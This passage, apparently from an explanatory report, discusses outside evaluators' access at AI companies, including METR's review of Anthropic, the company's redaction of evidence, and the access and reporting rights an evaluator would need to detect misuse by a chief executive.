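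Outside evaluators could close part of this gap. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR has already had a version of this access, reviewing internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewing employees. Chan and Huamani reported that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

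METR's assessment of the speed of AI development at Anthropic shows how little of an evaluator's evidence may reach the public, though it did not cover hidden loyalties or improper orders. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," which is a reasonable concern. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

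Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the evidence. That may still be far better than trusting the company alone, particularly if several evaluators see the same material. An evaluator looking for misuse by a chief executive would need more than METR's task required: the internal versions of the models, records of who had trained and used them, and a right to report to someone the chief executive could not overrule. It would also need access that the company could not withdraw in response to difficult questions, whereas METR had access at Anthropic's invitation.
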